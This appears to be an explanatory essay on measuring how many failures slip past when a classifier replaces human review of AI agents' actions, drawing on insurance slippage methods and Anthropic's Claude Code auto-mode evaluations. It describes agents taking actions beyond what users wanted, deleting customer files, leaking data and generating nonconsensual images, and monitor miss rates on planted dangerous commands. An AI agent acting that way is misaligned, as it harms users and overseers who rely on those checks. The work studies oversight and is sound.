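A score that barely helps in the calculation can still be very useful for choosing which records to read. In *stratified auditing*, the developer groups the passed records by score, samples each group at its own rate and weights the results, as in the earlier example of records with warning signs.

Suppose again that there are 980 missed failures and that the top-scored tenth holds 80% of them. That makes 784 failures among 98,000 records and 196 among the other 882,000. For a group of *N* records with failure rate *p*, of which specialists read *n*, the standard error of the estimated number of failures is *N*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If the developer splits its 6,000 audits equally, the standard errors are

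top-scored tenth: 98,000 × √(0.008 × 0.992 / 3,000) ≈ 160

the rest: 882,000 × √(0.00022 × 0.99978 / 3,000) ≈ 240

Squaring these, adding them and taking the square root gives about 290, compared with 400 for a simple random audit. To match 290 with a random audit, the developer would have to read about 11,500 records, which would cost $57,500.

The gain depends on how well the score ranks missed failures.

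| Share of missed failures in the top-scored tenth | Standard error with an equal split | Random audit with the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (the score is useless) | 510 | 3,700 records |
| 50% | 400 | 6,000 records |
| 80% | 290 | 11,500 records |
| 95% | 210 | 21,400 records |

An equal split between the top tenth of records and the rest does worse than simple random auditing if the top tenth holds less than half of the missed failures, because half the audits go to a tenth of the records. The developer will also find it hard to know that share in advance. If an earlier random audit found six failures, five of them in the top tenth, the true share could be anywhere from 36% to nearly 100%.

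*Neyman allocation*, the split that minimises the standard error, gives each group audits in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its human verdicts. In the 80% case, that means about 2,400 audits in the top tenth and 3,600 in the rest, for a standard error of 280. An equal split is nearly as good there but can be a poor choice elsewhere. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by the model's stated confidence and simulated audits of 200 answers to estimate its accuracy. The typical error was 4.6 percentage points when each group got the same number of audits and 2.5 points when audits were assigned in proportion to group size. A simple random audit would have had an error of about 2.8 points. GPT-5.5 was confident about most answers, so the equal split put too many audits in small groups.

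The method doesn't need accurate confidence figures, because it uses them only to form the groups. Several of the models were far too confident, but the failure rate in each group comes from human verdicts on a random sample.

Kim also varies the audit rate, but bases it on how well the judge predicts human ratings in each group, measured by ρ². If ρ² is 0.8 in one group and 0.1 in another, this takes up to 12.9% fewer human reviews than using a single rate. With values of 0.6 and 0.3, the reduction is barely 2%.

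### Stopping an audit early

An ordinary 95% range is valid only if the developer fixes the size of the audit beforehand. With *anytime-valid* methods, the developer can check the results every day and stop whenever it likes. These methods produce a new range after each case, and there is at least a 95% chance that all of these ranges contain the true rate.

Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, combine such ranges with AI judges. Their method handles cases one at a time:

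1. The AI judges score the new case.
2. A model trained on earlier audits predicts how variable the human verdict is for cases like this one. More variable cases get a higher chance of an audit, and every case gets at least some minimum chance.
3. A random draw decides whether a human reviews the case. If so, the method divides the gap between the human verdict and the prediction by the chance of an audit, as in inverse probability weighting.
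4. For each possible value of the true rate, the method places an imaginary bet against that value, starting with a stake of $1. If the value is correct, the bets are fair, and the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The method discards any value whose stake gets that far, and the values left over form the range.

Whether the ranges are valid depends on the random draws, not on the judges. Gao and colleagues tested this in simulations with 10,000 cases and three judges. In one test, they shifted all three judges' scores in the same direction. In another, they raised the correlation between the judges' errors from about 0.16 to 0.82. In a third, all three judges misread the same 8% of cases, responding in the wrong direction to a factor that influenced the human verdicts. In all three tests, the ranges contained the true rate at least 95% of the time, and the method needed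 fewer human labels than the competing methods.

With ordinary judges, the method took 620 human labels on average to reach a range 10 percentage points wide, while the best competitor took 734. On real data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, it took about 870 labels, compared with 1,100. Auditing the cases on which the three judges disagreed most was much worse than auditing at random. Judges that miss the same errors agree with one another, so their disagreement doesn't reliably show where humans would find errors.

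Being able to stop at any time makes the estimate less precise. At the end of the simulation, the anytime-valid range was 5.4 points wide, compared with 3.4 points for the same method with a fixed stopping point. Since precision improves with the square root of the sample size, this is equivalent to discarding about 60% of the labels. The method also assumes that the mix of cases doesn't change during the audit and that human verdicts contain no errors.

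In all these experiments, the rate being estimated was between 50% and 62%. A range 5 points wide is informative for rates that high, but it is too wide to be useful for a failure rate of 0.1%. The test with judges that fail together supports the claim that the ranges stay valid when judges share a blind spot, but it doesn't show that the method would save labels when failures are rare.

### When failures are rare and the judge can't see them

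*Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested a rare failure, card fraud. Of 142,404 card transactions, 223 (0.16%) were fraudulent, and the paper estimated that rate from labels on 2.5% of the transactions. Each method produced a range meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time. When three methods used a model's scores to choose which transactions to label, their ranges contained the true rate in only 63%, 65% and 82% of 1,000 repetitions. Choosing transactions at random raised this to 92%, whether or not the estimate then used the scores.

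The researchers suspect that the model's confident mistakes made the problem worse. The model had given 39 of the 223 frauds less than a 1% chance of being fraud, so the score-guided methods seldom picked them. A sample that misses all such cases gives an estimate that is too low and a range that is too narrow, because nothing in the sample shows how much the model overlooks. This happened even though every transaction was at least half as likely to be selected as in a random draw. With common outcomes, the ranges were reliable, but the savings were still uncertain. The researchers' own method was more precise than random sampling on five of seven other datasets and less precise on two.

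The developer's stratified audit has the same weakness. The 882,000 low-scored records include 196 failures, so a sample of 3,000 from that group will contain no failures about half the time. The usual formula would then give an estimate of zero failures for the group and a standard error of about 160 for the whole pile, when the true figure is 290. The developer should instead apply the rule of three to the low-scored group, which allows for up to 882 missed failures.

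Moving more audits to the suspicious records would make the estimate less precise. If specialists read 5,700 records from the top tenth and only 300 from the rest, they would find more failures, but the standard error would rise to about 770, nearly twice that of a simple random audit.

The classifier's scores can't make the low-scored group cheaper to check, because the classifier rated any failures in that group as harmless. To show that the group contains fewer than 100 missed failures, specialists would have to read about 26,500 of its records and find no failures, at a cost of more than $132,000.

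## Weighting missed failures by the harm they do

Counting missed failures gives an incomplete log the same weight as a deleted customer database, though losing the database may do a thousand times more harm. Life insurers avoid this problem by adding up the relative mortality of the people they accept instead of counting errors.

### Calculating slippage from a small audit

*Confusing the Matrix* (Holt, 2023) illustrates the method with four classes. Holt is an actuary at RGA, a company that insures insurers. In his figures, 100% is roughly the average mortality of people the insurer accepts without a surcharge.

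| Risk class | Relative mortality |
|---|---|
| Best | 80% |
| Preferred | 100% |
| Standard | 120% |
| Decline | 480% |

Suppose an insurer audits 100 applicants whom its fast route approved, with these invented results:

| Class from the fast route | Full underwriting: best | Preferred | Standard | Decline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 42 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 50 |
| Preferred | 2 | 24 | 4 | 0 | 30 |
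| Standard | 0 | 2 | 17 | 1 | 20 |
| **Total** | 44 | 31 | 23 | 2 | 100 |

Weighted by relative mortality, the last column gives the deaths the insurer has priced in, and the bottom row gives the deaths it should expect:

priced in: 50 × 0.8 + 30 × 1.0 + 20 × 1.2 = 94.0

expected: 44 × 0.8 + 31 × 1.0 + 23 × 1.2 + 2 × 4.8 = 103.4

slippage: 103.4 / 94.0 = 1.10, or 10%

The fast route misclassified 17 people, and most of the slippage comes from two of them, whom full underwriting would have declined. If those two had belonged in the classes the fast route gave them, the expected total would fall to 95.8 and slippage to 1.9%.

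Holt first recommended averaging each person's ratio, but corrected this in *Confusing the Matrix Part II* (2023). If the fast route puts one "best" applicant in the standard class and one "standard" applicant in the best class, the errors cancel out, because the insurer has priced in exactly as many deaths as it should expect. But the individual ratios are 67% and 150%, which average 108%. A geometric average (multiplying the ratios and taking a root) can be too low. In Holt's invented audit of 300 cases, it gives slippage of 6.6%, while dividing the sums gives 10.9%. A year-by-year projection of the same policies gave 11.0% for the first year, which supports dividing the sums.

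This calculation counts every applicant equally, but a missed decline can cost an insurer more when the applicant has more cover. Insurers can account for this by filling each cell of the table with the total amount of cover instead of the number of applicants. If the two missed declines had each bought $1 million of cover and the other 98 people had each bought $250,000, slippage would be 32% instead of 10%.

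Age matters for a similar reason. Multiplying a 55-year-old's chance of death by 4.8 adds many more deaths than multiplying a 25-year-old's. Holt repeatedly assigned random ages and sexes to his 300 cases. In an assignment with especially high slippage, two of the three missed declines were a man of 45 and a woman of 55. In one with especially low slippage, the same two cases were both women of 35. Misclassification is also more common at older ages in practice, according to Munich Re's *Accelerated underwriting and mortality slippage in the Canadian life insurance market*, so a simple count will tend to understate the harm.

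The 10.9% applies to the first year of the policies. Over 25 years, the gap between risk classes narrows, and the lifetime figure also depends on how long the misclassified people keep paying. If they drop their policies as often as other people with their true risk, the lifetime figure is less than half of 10.9%. If they drop them only as often as other people paying the same low price, more of them stay, and it is only slightly below 10.9%. Holt finds arguments for both assumptions.

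### Accepting the wrong people and charging the wrong price

In an April 2026 analysis for RGA, Hu and Pickett separate two decisions that the slippage figure combines. *Risk selection* is deciding whether to insure someone, and *risk classification* is choosing a class for someone the insurer accepts. When the fast route accepts someone it should have declined, more insured people die. When it puts an accepted person in too good a class, this doesn't change who dies or when, but the insurer charges that person too little.

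In the small audit, 98 of the 100 people would have been accepted either way, and their average relative mortality is 95.7%. Adding the two missed declines raises the average to 103.4%, so the insurer can expect 8% more deaths per customer. The remaining two points of slippage come from pricing, because the insurer charged the 98 as if their relative mortality totaled 92.0 instead of 93.8.

The insurer can correct the pricing error fairly easily by raising its standards for the best class, but Hu and Pickett regard missed declines as a largely unavoidable result of underwriting with less evidence. They advise insurers to estimate the selection effect first, then adjust the class boundaries until total slippage is acceptable.

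A new process may also reject people whom full underwriting would have accepted. The usual formula ignores them, but the insurer's assumptions about them can reverse the result. Suppose both processes accept 950 applicants, only the new process accepts another 20, and only full underwriting accepts another 30. People accepted by full underwriting have an average relative mortality of 1, and those it declines average 5.

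- If the 30 are ordinary healthy applicants, the 950 also have a relative mortality of 1. The new pool's average is (950 + 20 × 5) / 970 = 1.08, so deaths per customer rise by 8%.
- If the new process rejected the 30 because it found real dangers that full underwriting overlooks, their relative mortality might be 5. All 980 people accepted by full underwriting still average 1, so the other 950 must average 0.87. The new pool's average is then (830 + 100) / 970 = 0.96, so deaths per customer fall by 4%.

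Hu and Pickett call the first assumption conservative and the second aggressive, and in earlier studies they reported the results of both as a range. An insurer can't easily find out which assumption is closer to the truth, because it has no death records for people it turned away.

The same question would arise if a developer's classifier blocked records without human review. A specialist would have passed some of the blocked records, and the developer would have to decide whether these were harmless or whether the classifier had detected something that specialists overlook. In the running example, specialists read the flagged records and release the ones they clear, so blocking doesn't affect the estimate.

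### Three answers from 156 cases

RGA's own data show how much the result can depend on such choices. *The Danger of Keeping it Too Simple with Digital Underwriting Evidence* (Hu, Pickett and Waas, 2025) studied whether electronic health records would improve two insurers' accelerated programmes. Underwriters judged past applications with and without the records. The researchers excluded applicants whom the existing process had declined and cases that needed more information, which left 156. With the records, underwriters would have declined 13 of these.

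The relative mortality of the 156 people added up to 1.38 times as much when underwriters used the health records as when they didn't. This one ratio supports three different figures for the saving:

| Figure | Calculation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 38% | 1.38 − 1 | How far deaths would exceed what the insurer had priced in |
| 27% | 1 − 1/1.38 | How far the ratio of actual to priced-in deaths would fall if the insurer used the records |
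| 14% | 1 − 1/1.17 | The same fall, leaving out the 13 declined applicants |

The 38% and 27% figures express the same gap as a share of different amounts. If the insurer had priced in $1 million of claims and should expect $1.38 million, the gap of $380,000 is 38% of the priced-in amount and 27% of the expected amount. Hu and colleagues recommend the 27% figure because the existing programme is the natural starting point for an insurer considering the records.

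The 14% excludes the part of the saving that depends on the unverified assumption that the 13 people would die as often as applicants whom full underwriting has declined in the past. Among the other 143, the ratio was 1.17, and the insurer could recover that difference by charging higher premiums. Hu and colleagues therefore treat 14% as a conservative estimate and 27% as an optimistic one.

If the existing process gave these 13 people the same average class as everybody else, the published ratios imply that they account for about 22 of the 38 points, or nearly 60%, though they are only 8% of the cases. If their true mortality were twice what the researchers assumed, the overall ratio would be about 1.69 instead of 1.38. The sample of 156 is also small, so the share of declines could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 14%.

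### How much depends on the declined applicants

Most misclassifications are mild. In a US study by Munich Re, about 70% of the unfavourable findings from random holdouts were standard risks who had received a preferred rate. But Munich Re notes that declines often determine the level of slippage, so the estimate depends heavily on the relative mortality that an insurer assumes for them. In the small audit, slippage would fall from 10% to 6% if the assumed mortality were 300% instead of 480%, and rise to 17% if it were 800%.

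Holt suggests that an insurer start from the worst medical risk it still accepts, then adjust for the share of declined applicants who smoke and for its reasons for declining people, some of which are not medical. *Surprise Findings* (2026), by PartnerRe, another reinsurer, puts the industry's usual assumption at about 500%. Using death records, PartnerRe estimates the average at about 550%, with a long tail of much higher values.

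Because of this tail, even an insurer that found 100 missed declines wouldn't know their average mortality precisely. PartnerRe's *Hidden Volatility* drew 10,000 random groups of 100 from its estimated distribution. The group averages ranged from 368% to 833%, and 90% of them fell between 443% and 642%. If 2% of approved applicants are missed declines, an insurer would have to audit about 5,000 policies to find 100 of them, and that 90% range would still leave total slippage uncertain by about two percentage points either way.

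Most audits are much smaller, so both the number of missed declines and their mortality are uncertain. PartnerRe's *The Volatility Effect of Declinable Labs in Small Sample Sizes* simulates 1,000 ten-year policies sold to 50-year-old men, with an average payout of $1 million. It covers six laboratory or body measurements, any one of which can justify a decline. PartnerRe took the frequency and mortality of bad results from a large set of past applicants and assumed that the insurer's other data would catch 50% to 80% of the bad results, depending on the measurement. It considers these rates typical of current programmes.

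Over 100,000 runs, the median number of declinable applicants who got through was 9, and the 10th and 90th percentiles were 5 and 13, the spread expected from chance alone. The added claims varied more, from about $124,000 at the 10th percentile to $452,000 at the 90th, with a median of $262,000. This is because a bad result could belong to an applicant for a $250,000 policy or a $3 million one, and some conditions are deadlier than others. Insurers with identical programmes could therefore see very different results from audits of 1,000 policies, purely by chance.

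Fewer people would get through with better data. When PartnerRe assumed that the insurer's other data would catch 90% to 95%, the median fell to 2 and the 10th percentile to 0. An insurer whose audit found no missed declines might then conclude that its programme had none.

### Bootstrapping an audit

The exact binomial interval gives a range for a count of failures, but slippage is a ratio of two weighted sums, and no simple formula gives its range. Holt and Shubert (2024) use the *bootstrap* in *Confusing the Matrix*, the last article in Holt's series. A computer draws 300 cases at random from the 300-case audit, returning each case before the next draw, so some cases appear several times and others not at all. It calculates slippage for this sample and repeats the process 100,000 times. The middle 90% of the results form the range.

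The original audit estimated slippage at 10.9%. Holt and Shubert consider an insurer that had allowed for 8% in its prices. With 300 cases, the audit's uncertainty range still includes 8%. With 3,000 cases in the same proportions, the range is narrow enough to rule out 8%, and the insurer would know it had underestimated slippage. The range extends further above the estimate than below it because the fast route has more ways to misclassify people too favourably than too harshly.

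Three of the 300 applicants (1%) were missed declines, and they account for 3.4 of the 10.9 points of slippage, nearly a third. Standard applicants who received a better class and people who should have paid a surcharge each contribute a similar amount. So declines don't always dominate, but they make the estimate unstable, because about one resample in 20 contains none of them and about one in 12 contains six or more.

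Holt and Shubert warn that if an audit finds no missed declines, every resample will also contain none, so the bootstrap will give a low estimate with a range that is much too narrow. Munich Re's 200-case study of health records, which found no applicants who should have been declined, would have had the same problem.

One remedy is *additive smoothing*, which adds a small number of imaginary cases to every cell of the table, but it is hard to decide how many to add. Suppose the small audit had covered only the 98 people who were acceptable either way.

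| Imaginary cases added to each cell | Estimated slippage |
|---|---|
| None | 2.0% |
| 0.1 | 3.2% |
| 0.5 | 7.7% |
| 1 | 12.7% |

Here the estimate depends more on the imaginary cases than on the real ones, though smoothing matters less as an audit grows. Holt and Shubert acknowledge that the choice is subjective and say insurers should test several values. They also suggest filling the empty cells with rates from earlier or industry-wide studies. This seems better when such studies exist, because the added numbers then have some basis.

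### One serious failure among six

The same arithmetic works for AI records if the developer replaces relative mortality with severity weights. For a simple random audit,

monthly slippage = (passed records / records read) × sum of the weights of the failures found

If the records had unequal chances of selection, the developer applies inverse probability weighting to the severity weights instead.

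The developer should add up the harm from false alarms separately from the harm from missed failures, so that one doesn't offset the other. An insurer's pricing errors can offset each other because the extra premium from an overcharged customer can help pay another customer's claim, but blocking a harmless record doesn't restore a file that an agent deleted.

The audit of 6,000 records found six failures. Suppose five were minor, such as incomplete logs, with a weight of 1 each, and in the sixth an agent deleted a customer's files, with a weight of 100. The weights add up to 105, which is 21 times the total without the deletion. Scaling up to all 980,000 passed records gives an estimate of about 17,000 units of harm a month with the deletion and about 820 without it.

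If the true rate of such deletions is one in 6,000, an audit of this size will find none 37% of the time. A developer whose audit found only the five minor failures would get a bootstrap range of about 160 to 1,600 units. By the rule of three, though, there could still be up to 490 deletions a month, or 49,000 units.

When the audit does find the one deletion, the bootstrap gives a range of roughly 300 to 50,000 units. Even then, the upper end is too low, because the exact binomial interval for one failure in 6,000 extends to 910 deletions a month, or 91,000 units.

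The earlier formula for the error in a check's total saving also applies here. The standard error of the total would be about 41% of the estimate if the six failures were equally harmful, but it is about 95% with these unequal weights. To reduce this error to 20%, the developer would need to find about 136 failures with the same mix of weights, which would take about 136,000 records and cost $680,000.

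The developer needs fewer audits if it concentrates them where serious failures can happen. Suppose that 50,000 of the passed records come from jobs in which the agent had permission to delete data or move money. A random audit of 6,000 would include only about 300 of these. If specialists read 3,000 of them instead and found no serious failures, the developer could conclude that there were fewer than about 50 a month in that group, compared with the limit of 490 from a random audit of 6,000. The developer would still need the other 3,000 audits for the remaining 930,000 records, because an agent might do serious damage in a way that its permissions were supposed to prevent.

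The estimate also depends on the weight itself:

| Weight of the deletion | Estimated harm a month | Share due to the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 980 units | 17% |
| 10 | 2,450 units | 67% |
| 100 | 17,150 units | 95% |
| 1,000 | 164,150 units | 99.5% |

At a weight of 100 or more, the other five failures hardly affect the estimate. Doubling the estimated harm from a deletion would nearly double the slippage. The developer should therefore report the number of failures of each kind alongside the weighted total, so that readers can apply their own weights. It should also set the weights before the specialists start reading, because a small change to the definition of "serious" could otherwise hide an unfavorable result.

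### Where AI severity weights could come from

Insurers base their weights on more than a century of death records, but AI developers have no comparable records. Most published weights for AI errors were designed to rank systems rather than measure harm.

Some of the longest-used weights come from machine translation. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) gave a weight of 1 to minor errors, 5 to most major errors, and 25 to a passage that was not really a translation. The researchers tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it gave stable scores that still distinguished between systems. They dropped a separate "critical" level because they expected people to disagree about which errors belonged in it. *LQM* (2026), a translation metric, uses weights of 1, 5 and 25 for minor, major and critical errors.

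*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring harm. Physicians rated 4,249 possible actions in 100 medical cases, judging how much a patient could suffer if a doctor took a wrong action or omitted a right one. Three physicians rated each action. If only some of them called an error severe, it counted as moderate. Mild, moderate and severe errors had weights of 1, 8 and 24. The harm categories rest on expert judgement about patients, but the researchers chose the weights because they kept the ranking of AI models stable.

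Such weights may be good enough for choosing between two classifiers. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026), a study of voice assistants, replaced its severity weights with a simple scale from 5 down to 1 and got the same ranking. The ranking changed when the researchers counted only unsafe actions, or when they counted each decision the assistant put off as half an error. The choice of which failures to count can therefore affect a ranking more than the weight given to each one.

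Slippage is an amount of harm, so the weights affect it directly. With a weight of 24 for the deletion, the developer's six failures would add up to 29 instead of 105. If three specialists all had to agree, as the physicians must, and one called the deletion moderate, its weight would fall to 8 and the total to 13. Requiring agreement is a reasonable precaution against exaggerated ratings, but it makes an estimate of rare serious harm less cautious.

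Another possible source of weights is a scale tied to physical outcomes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, described five levels of severity for ten kinds of harm. The highest level includes more than a million deaths, or financial losses from $100 billion to over $10 trillion. Such descriptions help people rate different kinds of harm consistently, but they don't provide weights, since the financial range for this level alone spans a factor of at least 100. Setting that range equal to a million deaths would value a death at anything from $100,000 to $10 million.

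Records of past incidents could show which kinds of failure have led to harm. The MIT AI Incident Tracker, which *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analyses, rates about 1,500 incidents from 0 to 5 on ten kinds of harm. But a developer can't use incident databases to work out how often a failure causes harm. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, point out that the AI Incident Database relies on media reports, which overrepresent prominent cases and underrepresent minor ones. A developer that based its weights on such reports would probably overestimate the average harm of a deleted file, because the media rarely cover deletions that staff reverse within minutes.

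For failures with a repair cost, the developer could measure harm in dollars, much as Hu and Kocisak put a cost of $69 on one misclassified applicant. If redoing an incomplete log costs $20, and restoring a customer's files and compensating the customer costs $2,000 on average, the ratio is the 100-to-1 used above and slippage is about $343,000 a month. The average should include cases in which no harm occurs. If one skipped laboratory test in ten leads to $5,000 of harm and the other nine to none, each skipped test should count as $500. Dollars work less well for a death or a loss of privacy, because the developer would have to state a value and defend it.

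Serious failures can be estimated from mild ones, which are far more common, but the estimate may be too low if the mild failures come from easier tasks. Seismologists use the frequency of small earthquakes to predict that of large ones. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) tried a similar method on 21 language models, scoring the severity of factual errors from 0 to 4. Wang fitted a curve to each model's errors on easy questions and used it to predict the number of errors scoring 3 or more on hard questions. The prediction was too low for 17 models and within a factor of 1.5 of the true number for only four. Hard questions made errors of every severity more common. A developer could likewise underestimate serious failures by extrapolating from routine jobs to difficult ones.

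Wang also found that models with similar error rates can differ in how severe their errors are. He found 85 such pairs among the 210 possible pairs of models when humans rated severity, but only 31 when AI judges did. He attributes the gap to AI judges scoring severe errors within too narrow a range. The exact counts call for caution because the models were fairly small and some of his other findings changed direction when he altered the cut-off for a severe error. Still, a developer that lets an AI judge assign severity should have specialists check the failures the judge rates as moderate, since a few may be severe failures, which account for most of the total harm.

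Adding up weights one record at a time can also miss harm that comes from repetition. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) gives the example of the chatbot Grok, which at its peak produced about 6,700 sexual images an hour of people who had not consented. A reviewer might rate each image 2 or 3 out of 5 for severity, but the researchers rate the whole episode 4 or 5. They note that EU rules already require financial firms to combine related computer incidents that have the same root cause. The developer could similarly weight the group as well as each record. If an agent disclosed a different customer's address in each of 1,000 records, the developer would assess the group as a leak of 1,000 addresses. If the agent deleted the same file in 1,000 records, the harm might be no greater than if it had deleted the file once.

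## When the human reviewers also miss failures

The developer's audit found 6 failures in 6,000 passed records, which extrapolates to 980 missed failures a month. This estimate assumes that the specialists judge every record correctly. If they overlook some failures, more get through than estimated, but some also got through when specialists read every record.

Suppose specialists catch 80% of the failures they read, and whether they miss a failure doesn't depend on whether the classifier missed it. The true number of failures would then be 2,500 among the flagged records, where specialists confirmed 2,000, and 1,225 among the passed records, rather than 980.

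| | Flagged records | Passed records | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures specialists would catch | 2,000 | 980 | 2,980 |
| Failures specialists would overlook | 500 | 245 | 745 |
| All failures | 2,500 | 1,225 | 3,725 |

Under full reading, 745 failures a month got through. With the classifier, specialists still overlook 500 of the flagged failures and never see the 1,225 among the passed records, so 1,725 get through. The switch adds 980, the same number the audit estimated, because the failures that specialists overlook get through under either system. The classifier's miss rate is also still 33%, whether calculated as 1,225 out of 3,725 or 980 out of 2,980.

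Specialists can also fail an acceptable record by mistake, and this error doesn't cancel out. If they did so once in every 2,000 acceptable records, about three of the six failures in the audit would be mistakes, and the estimate of 980 would be about twice as high as it should be. A second specialist can check the six failed records for $30, but to look for missed failures among the other 5,994, the developer would have to pay for almost the whole audit again.

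The calculation also assumes that specialists catch the same share of failures in the audit as they did when they read every record. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews experiments in which people found a smaller share of targets when 2% of trials contained one than when 50% did. Fewer than 0.4% of the developer's records were failures under full reading, compared with about 8% in the audit, where specialists read the sampled records mixed with flagged ones. If specialists catch 80% of failures now but caught only 50% when they read everything, about 1,860 failures a month used to get through. The switch would then have reduced that number by about 140, even though the audit showed an increase of 980. To measure slippage, the developer needs to know what share of failures the old review caught in practice, which may be much lower than the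 share its specialists can catch under good conditions.

### Shared blind spots

Specialists and classifiers probably don't make mistakes independently. Both may miss a subtle failure, and a classifier trained on the specialists' past verdicts may learn to pass the kinds of failures they missed.

Obradović (2022), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, works out how wrong a published miss rate can be when nobody knows how the errors overlap. The main example is a rapid Covid test, which missed 15.4% of the patients whom a PCR test identified as infected. Suppose PCR catches only 90% of infections and never raises a false alarm. For every 100 patients it identifies, it then overlooks about 11. If the rapid test missed all of those as well, its true miss rate would be

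(15.4 + 11.1) / 111.1 = 23.9%

Few of the people who tested negative on PCR tested positive on the rapid test, so the rapid test can't have caught many of the 11. That puts the lower limit at 20%, which is above the published 15.4%.

By the same reasoning, the developer's range is wider. If specialists overlook 745 failures, the classifier may have flagged all of them or none, so its true miss rate could be anywhere from 26% to 46%. Obradović narrows such ranges by assuming a "tendency to wrongly agree", meaning that when the reference test makes an error, the other test is more likely than not to make the same one. Under that assumption, the classifier misses at least 36% of failures.

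The 80% figure may be too high. The easiest way to measure it is to have a second specialist reread flagged records, where failures are plentiful, but the classifier already detected those failures. Suppose specialists catch 80% of the failures in flagged records but only 40% of those in passed records. The 980 would then be 40% of 2,450 failures.

| Share of failures specialists catch | Got through under full reading | Get through now | Added by the switch | Classifier's true miss rate |
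|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 980 | 980 | 33% |
| 80% of flagged and of passed | 745 | 1,725 | 980 | 33% |
| 80% of flagged, 40% of passed | 1,970 | 2,950 | 980 | 49% |

The audit would look the same in all three cases. Slippage is still 980, but in the last row three times as many failures get through as the developer believes.

An imperfect reference can also make a good check look bad. For campylobacter, a gut infection, laboratories traditionally compared new tests with a bacterial culture, which misses a fair number of cases. *Different latent class models were used and evaluated for assessing the accuracy* estimated the accuracy of five tests on 623 samples without assuming that any of them was always correct. Two of the newer tests caught more than 97% of infections. They looked worse than they were when compared with the culture, because some of their correct positives counted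 as false alarms. Similarly, in the 80% example, 500 of the 18,000 flags that the developer counts as false alarms are failures that the specialists overlooked.

If the developer only wants to know which of two classifiers is better, the specialists' mistakes may not matter much. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* reports simulations in which an imperfect reference caused little bias in the difference between two tests, unless only one test's errors were strongly correlated with the reference's. This could easily happen if the developer compared a classifier trained on the specialists' verdicts with one built some other way.

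### Why percentage slippage needs a baseline

An insurer can express slippage as a percentage, such as 10%, because some policyholders will die however carefully it selects them, so it always has a substantial number of expected deaths to divide by. If the developer assumes that specialists are perfect, then no failures got through before the switch, and calculating the percentage would mean dividing 980 by zero, which is undefined. If specialists are imperfect, the percentage can be calculated, but it depends mostly on how many failures the developer assumes they miss.

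| Share of failures specialists catch | Got through under full reading | Increase after the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,980 | 33% |
| 80% | 745 | 132% |
| 95% | 157 | 625% |
| 100% | 0 | undefined |

The same 980 added failures can therefore seem modest or alarming when expressed as a percentage. The developer should report the number of added failures, or the harm they cause in severity-weighted units or dollars. It should give a percentage only if it has measured how many failures the specialists used to miss.

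### Approval fatigue in Claude Code

The AI company Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on replacing human review with a classifier. Its coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask the user for permission before it ran commands or changed files. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced "auto mode", in which a classifier, instead of the user, decides whether to allow most of the riskier actions. The company said in the launch post, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, that some risky actions might still get through, for example when the user's intent was ambiguous.

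Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users were accepting 93% of permission requests, and attributes part of the problem to "approval fatigue", in which people who have to approve one request after another stop reading them. By August, users were accepting 97%. Most requests are harmless, so a high acceptance rate alone doesn't prove inattention. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval but only 3% of individual requests, so they evidently do read some of what they are asked to approve.

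*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites research in which people paid less attention to a warning the more often they saw it. It also cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users both turn on automatic approval and interrupt the agent more often. A comparison between permission requests and a classifier leaves out these interruptions, which are another way for people to catch failures.

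### The March 2026 evaluation

Anthropic's classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. The second reasons about whatever the first flagged and clears many of the false alarms. Anthropic reported these rates:

| Test set | Cases | Error counted | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | Allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
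| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |
| Ordinary actions in employees' sessions | 10,000 | Blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |

The second stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 20 but more than doubled the miss rate on real cases. Anthropic chose to accept more misses so that the agent would not constantly stop over harmless actions.

The 17% is about 9 of the 52 cases, with an exact 95% range of 8% to 30%. (The first stage's 6.6% doesn't match a whole number of cases, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs.) The synthetic set is large enough to give a range of roughly 4% to 7%, but it covers only one kind of danger, and Anthropic generated the attempts itself.

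The 52 real cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so they exclude any dangerous action that the employee approved and nobody noticed later. If the classifier also tends to pass such actions, its true miss rate is higher than 17%, for the same reason that the rapid Covid test's true miss rate was higher than 15.4%.

Anthropic called the classifier's 17% miss rate a substantial improvement for users who had been skipping permission checks altogether, but said that switching to the classifier was "arguably a regression" for users who read every request carefully. It had not yet measured how many dangerous actions an ordinary user would catch.

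### The August 2026 planted-command test

Anthropic compared human reviewers with auto mode's classifier when it made auto mode the default for most subscribers (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). In the experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment, knowing that they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%).

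Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed 6 that testers refused. Subtraction gives the other two cells.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Classifier blocked** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| **Classifier allowed** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

By these figures, if Anthropic had treated the testers' verdicts as the truth, the classifier would have appeared to miss only 6 of 143 dangerous commands, or 4%, when it really missed 11%. Its 800 correct blocks would have counted as false alarms.

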